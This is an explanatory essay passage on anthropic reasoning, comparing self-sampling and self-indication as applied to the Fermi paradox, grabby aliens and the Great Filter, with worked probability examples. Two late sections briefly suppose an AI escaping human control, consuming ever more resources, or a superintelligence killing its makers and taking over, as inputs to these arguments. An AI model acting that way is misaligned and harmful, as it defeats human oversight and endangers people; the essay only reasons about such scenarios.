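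Suppose two possible universes are equally likely at the start, and each technological species counts as one observer. In the sparse universe, ten species arise and all ten see an empty sky. In the crowded universe, 1,000 arise, of which 900 see neighbours and 100 see an empty sky. Given that our sky is empty, which universe are we more likely to be in?

| | Sparse universe | Crowded universe |
|---|---|---|
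| Species in total | 10 | 1,000 |
| Species that see an empty sky | 10 | 100 |
| Share that see an empty sky | 100% | 10% |
| Probability under self-sampling | 91% | 9% |
| Probability under self-indication | 9% | 91% |

Self-sampling compares the shares, and self-indication compares the numbers. The same facts therefore lead to opposite answers.

Both rules have well-known problems. With self-sampling, the answer depends on the reference class. If it included only species that see an empty sky, the share would be 100% in both universes and each would keep its probability of 50%. Self-indication can make people confident in a theory without experimental evidence. Bostrom imagined a presumptuous philosopher who tells physicists to cancel an experiment because one of their two theories predicts a trillion times as many observers and must therefore be right. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves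 Panspermia* applies this reasoning to whether life can travel between stars. Universes in which it can might have a billion times as many civilizations as the others, so by this rule we should expect to live in one, even without direct evidence that life can make the journey.

### How the rules change the estimates

In Olson's earlier calculation, the chance that expanding civilizations start at a rate within a factor of ten of his upper limit was at most about 10%. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, add self-indication. The number of young civilizations that find themselves in unoccupied space is proportional to

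*γ* · *e*^(−*x*)

Here *γ* is the rate at which civilizations like ours appear, and *x* is the average number of expanding civilizations that would have reached a given point by now. The first factor favours a high rate because more civilizations then arise, while the second favours a low one because expansion leaves less space for new civilizations. Olson and Ord initially treat every order of magnitude of *γ* as equally likely, from extremely rare to very common.

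With their formulas, the probability that the rate is within a factor of ten of Olson's limit, or above it, rises to about 90%, and on average half of the universe is already full. The chance of seeing no expanding civilization is *v*³, where *v* is the speed of expansion as a fraction of light speed. This is 13% at 0.5*c*, 51% at 0.8*c* and 97% at 0.99*c*. For someone who accepts self-indication, an empty sky is therefore surprising if civilizations spread slowly, but not if they spread at nearly the speed of light.

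Before we look at the sky, however, the rule makes slow expansion much more likely, because slow expansion leaves more room for civilizations like ours. Olson and Ord show that the rule weights each possible speed *v* in proportion to 1/*v*³. If speeds of 0.1*c* and 0.9*c* seemed equally likely at first, the slower one now has a probability of 99.9%. A survey that finds nothing then raises the probability of the faster speed.

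| Share of visible expanding civilizations that a survey would detect | Probability of 0.1*c* after it finds none |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 63% |
| All | 50% |

Olson and Ord don't say which row describes present astronomy, but they do offer a prediction that people could test long before they could survey the universe. If self-indication is right, Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to the stars at a fifth of the speed of light, should run into unexpected difficulties, because nobody anywhere can travel much faster. Engineering projects often run into difficulties, though, so a failure would be weak evidence for self-indication unless it revealed a limit that applied to every design.

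In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Finnveden (2019) explains the result with a simpler case. Among 10^22 stars, roughly the number in the observable universe, civilizations might appear at a rate of one per 10^10, 10^20 or 10^30 stars. The first rate would produce a trillion civilizations, at least one of which should have reached us. The second would produce about 100, few enough that we might have seen none. At the third rate, we would almost certainly be alone. Under self-indication, the second rate gets ten billion times as much weight as the third, because it produces that many more civilizations like ours.

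In his full model, Finnveden starts with a deliberately pessimistic guess about the origin of life, a median of once per 10^100 planets. He estimates that about 1.7 × 10^16 Earth-like planets were close enough and old enough for civilizations from them to have reached us at 80% of light speed. Without self-indication, the silence would hardly count against any probability below about 10^−20 that a planet produces such a civilization. With self-indication, the median probability is 3.9 × 10^−17. Multiplied by the number of planets, this gives about 0.7 civilizations that should have reached us by now, so the chance that none did is about 50%. The pessimistic starting point hardly matters, because self-indication favors higher probabilities until they become hard to reconcile with the silence.

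If Finnveden is right, alien civilizations will already occupy 95% of the space our probes could reach by the time the probes get there. He later says he is confident only that alien civilizations would occupy between 30% and 95% of space if we never expanded.

He prefers a theory in which our existence doesn't change the probabilities, but our decisions matter more if many copies of us are making them. He doesn't treat self-indication as the correct rule for belief, but for a person who cares about the total amount of good, his theory leads to the same actions. It gives that person a reason to act as if the universe were crowded, but it isn't evidence that anyone else has had a singularity.

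Self-sampling can give the opposite result. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* applies both rules to similar models. Self-indication makes it almost certain that there are many grabby civilizations in our future light cone, the region that a signal leaving Earth now could reach. Under self-sampling from young civilizations, it is about 85% likely that there are none. Hanson and colleagues implicitly used this self-sampling rule but reached the opposite conclusion.

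The disagreement is again mostly about small stars. Self-sampling favours universes in which a date and a planet like ours are typical. They could easily be typical without grabby civilizations if the planets of long-lived stars are uninhabitable. If those planets certainly can support advanced life, even self-sampling makes grabby civilizations likely. Studying the atmospheres of planets around red dwarfs could therefore do more to settle the disagreement than another search for alien machines.

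Even in a universe with thousands of expanding civilizations, we could easily search for the whole of human history and find none. In one simulated universe that fits our observations especially well under both rules, about 7,000 grabby civilizations appear in a region the size of the observable universe. They control 22% of that region now, and their light has reached 35% of it. The median wait until one became visible from Earth would be 1.5 billion years, and the chance of that happening in the next century would be one in 20 million.

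### Does the rate look finely tuned?

Kipping's model of spreading machines in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* gives the same result in a simpler form. It assumes that young civilizations appear at a rate proportional to that of spreading machines. The number of young civilizations in unoccupied space is then greatest when machines occupy 63% of the universe. Under self-sampling, the fact that we exist in an unoccupied place does not by itself favor either a nearly empty universe or a nearly full one.

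Kipping also finds it strange that the rate must be so low. For a universe like ours to have room for us, machines that spread through space must arise no more than about once per 10^20 stars per billion years. He compares this with the cosmological constant, which governs the accelerating expansion of the universe and is about 10^120 times smaller than physicists would expect. If the constant were much larger, galaxies could not have formed. Steven Weinberg used this fact in 1987 to predict its approximate value before anyone had measured it.

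The comparison is weaker than it looks. A rate as low as one in 10^20 needn't be surprising, because the rate is the product of many probabilities, including the probability that life starts, which may itself be far lower. A rate of one in 10^50 would easily satisfy Kipping's limit. The rate needs tuning only if there is also a reason for it to be high. Self-indication provides such a reason, and together with the limit it does confine the rate to a narrow range. Kipping acknowledges that the rate isn't a fundamental constant and that the analogy is structural.

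He also argues that self-indication supports the existence of spreading machines. Without them, self-indication would lead us to expect a universe crowded with civilizations, which seems to conflict with the silence. Something must therefore keep the number of civilizations down, and spreading machines would do so. He allows that other explanations are possible. One is that many civilizations exist but are quiet, since searches have covered too little of the sky to rule this out.

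### Does the silence make an explosion on Earth unlikely?

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* treats the silence as a reason for hope. It argues that if AI on Earth could escape human control and use ever more resources, the same should have happened on countless other planets, and we would see the results. We don't, so the post concludes that something probably stops the growth first. It places this limit within the next five to seven factors of ten in energy use, far below the output of a star.

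The conclusion requires that technological species were common in the part of the universe we can see, that AI develops on Earth much as it did elsewhere, and that we would notice an intelligence explosion. The first premise is the weakest. Suppose such species were either common or absent, and AI either often leads to an explosion we would notice or never does. The silence rules out only the case where species were common and AI often led to explosions.

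| Initial chance that earlier species were common | Chance that AI never leads to a noticeable explosion, before the silence | After the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 50% | 91% |

A person who already thinks we may be the first can therefore learn very little about AI from the sky. One commenter on the post argues that a civilization that survived AI would also want to expand, and since we see none of those either, the more natural explanation is that there were few civilizations of any kind. Another commenter doubts that a superintelligence would build anything we could recognize. If so, even an observer who was certain that others came before us could rule out only the kind of intelligence explosion on Earth that would be recognizable from a distance.

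### Does it make an explosion fatal?

*SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) applies self-indication to the Great Filter and reaches a much darker conclusion. Suppose that one planet in a million produces a civilization that spreads. If the filter comes early, only one planet in a million reaches our stage, and its civilization goes on to spread. If it comes late, all million planets reach our stage, but only one civilization spreads. The sky would be equally empty in both cases. Since the late filter produces a million times as many civilizations at our stage, self-indication multiplies the odds of a late filter over an early one by a million, which would make our own future look very bleak.

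The argument is much weaker without self-indication. Sandberg and colleagues find that the silence by itself mainly supports rare life and an early filter. The abstract of a longer paper by Grace, quoted in Synthetic Zero's *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), compares three rules for reasoning from one's existence. Two of them always raise the estimated risk of human extinction, while self-sampling gives different results for some parameter values.

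Olson and Ord reach a similar conclusion with their own model. If *q* is the chance that a civilization like ours goes on to expand, each possible value of *q* is weighted in proportion to 1/*q*. Suppose our chance of surviving until we can expand is either 90% or 10%, and both seem equally likely at first, so the average is 50%. After the update, the lower value has a probability of 90%, and the average drops to 18%. According to Olson and Ord, no survey of the sky can reverse this, and only beginning to expand would restore the original estimate.

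They say that this update makes every universal and independent obstacle more likely, including extinction and a choice to stay at home. We therefore can't conclude from it that humanity will die out, and someone who was already confident that most civilizations choose to stay home could remain fairly optimistic about our survival.

*SIA won't doom you* objects that arguments about the Great Filter must take time into account, because we know roughly how old the Galaxy and the universe are. That may be a fair criticism of Grace's original version, but Olson and Ord include the date of our appearance in their model, and it cancels out of the final formula. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* raises a stranger objection. If advanced civilizations can simulate people with experiences like ours, self-indication should also favour universes with enormous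 numbers of simulated people. Those universes need civilizations that got past the filter, so self-indication no longer points clearly to extinction.

Even if Grace's argument is right, it doesn't show that a superintelligence will probably kill us and take over. A takeover is not a filter if the machines then spread. In Olson and Ord's model, *q* should include expansion by such machines, and self-indication makes a low *q* more likely whether the makers or their machines expand. The argument would therefore make a takeover followed by expansion less likely. Inferring a fatal intelligence explosion from self-indication also requires assuming that the machines usually die with their makers or stay at home.

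Olson and Ord are pessimistic about survival for the same reason that they predict interstellar travel is slow. If engineers on Earth show that spacecraft can travel between galaxies at close to the speed of light, they will undermine both conclusions.
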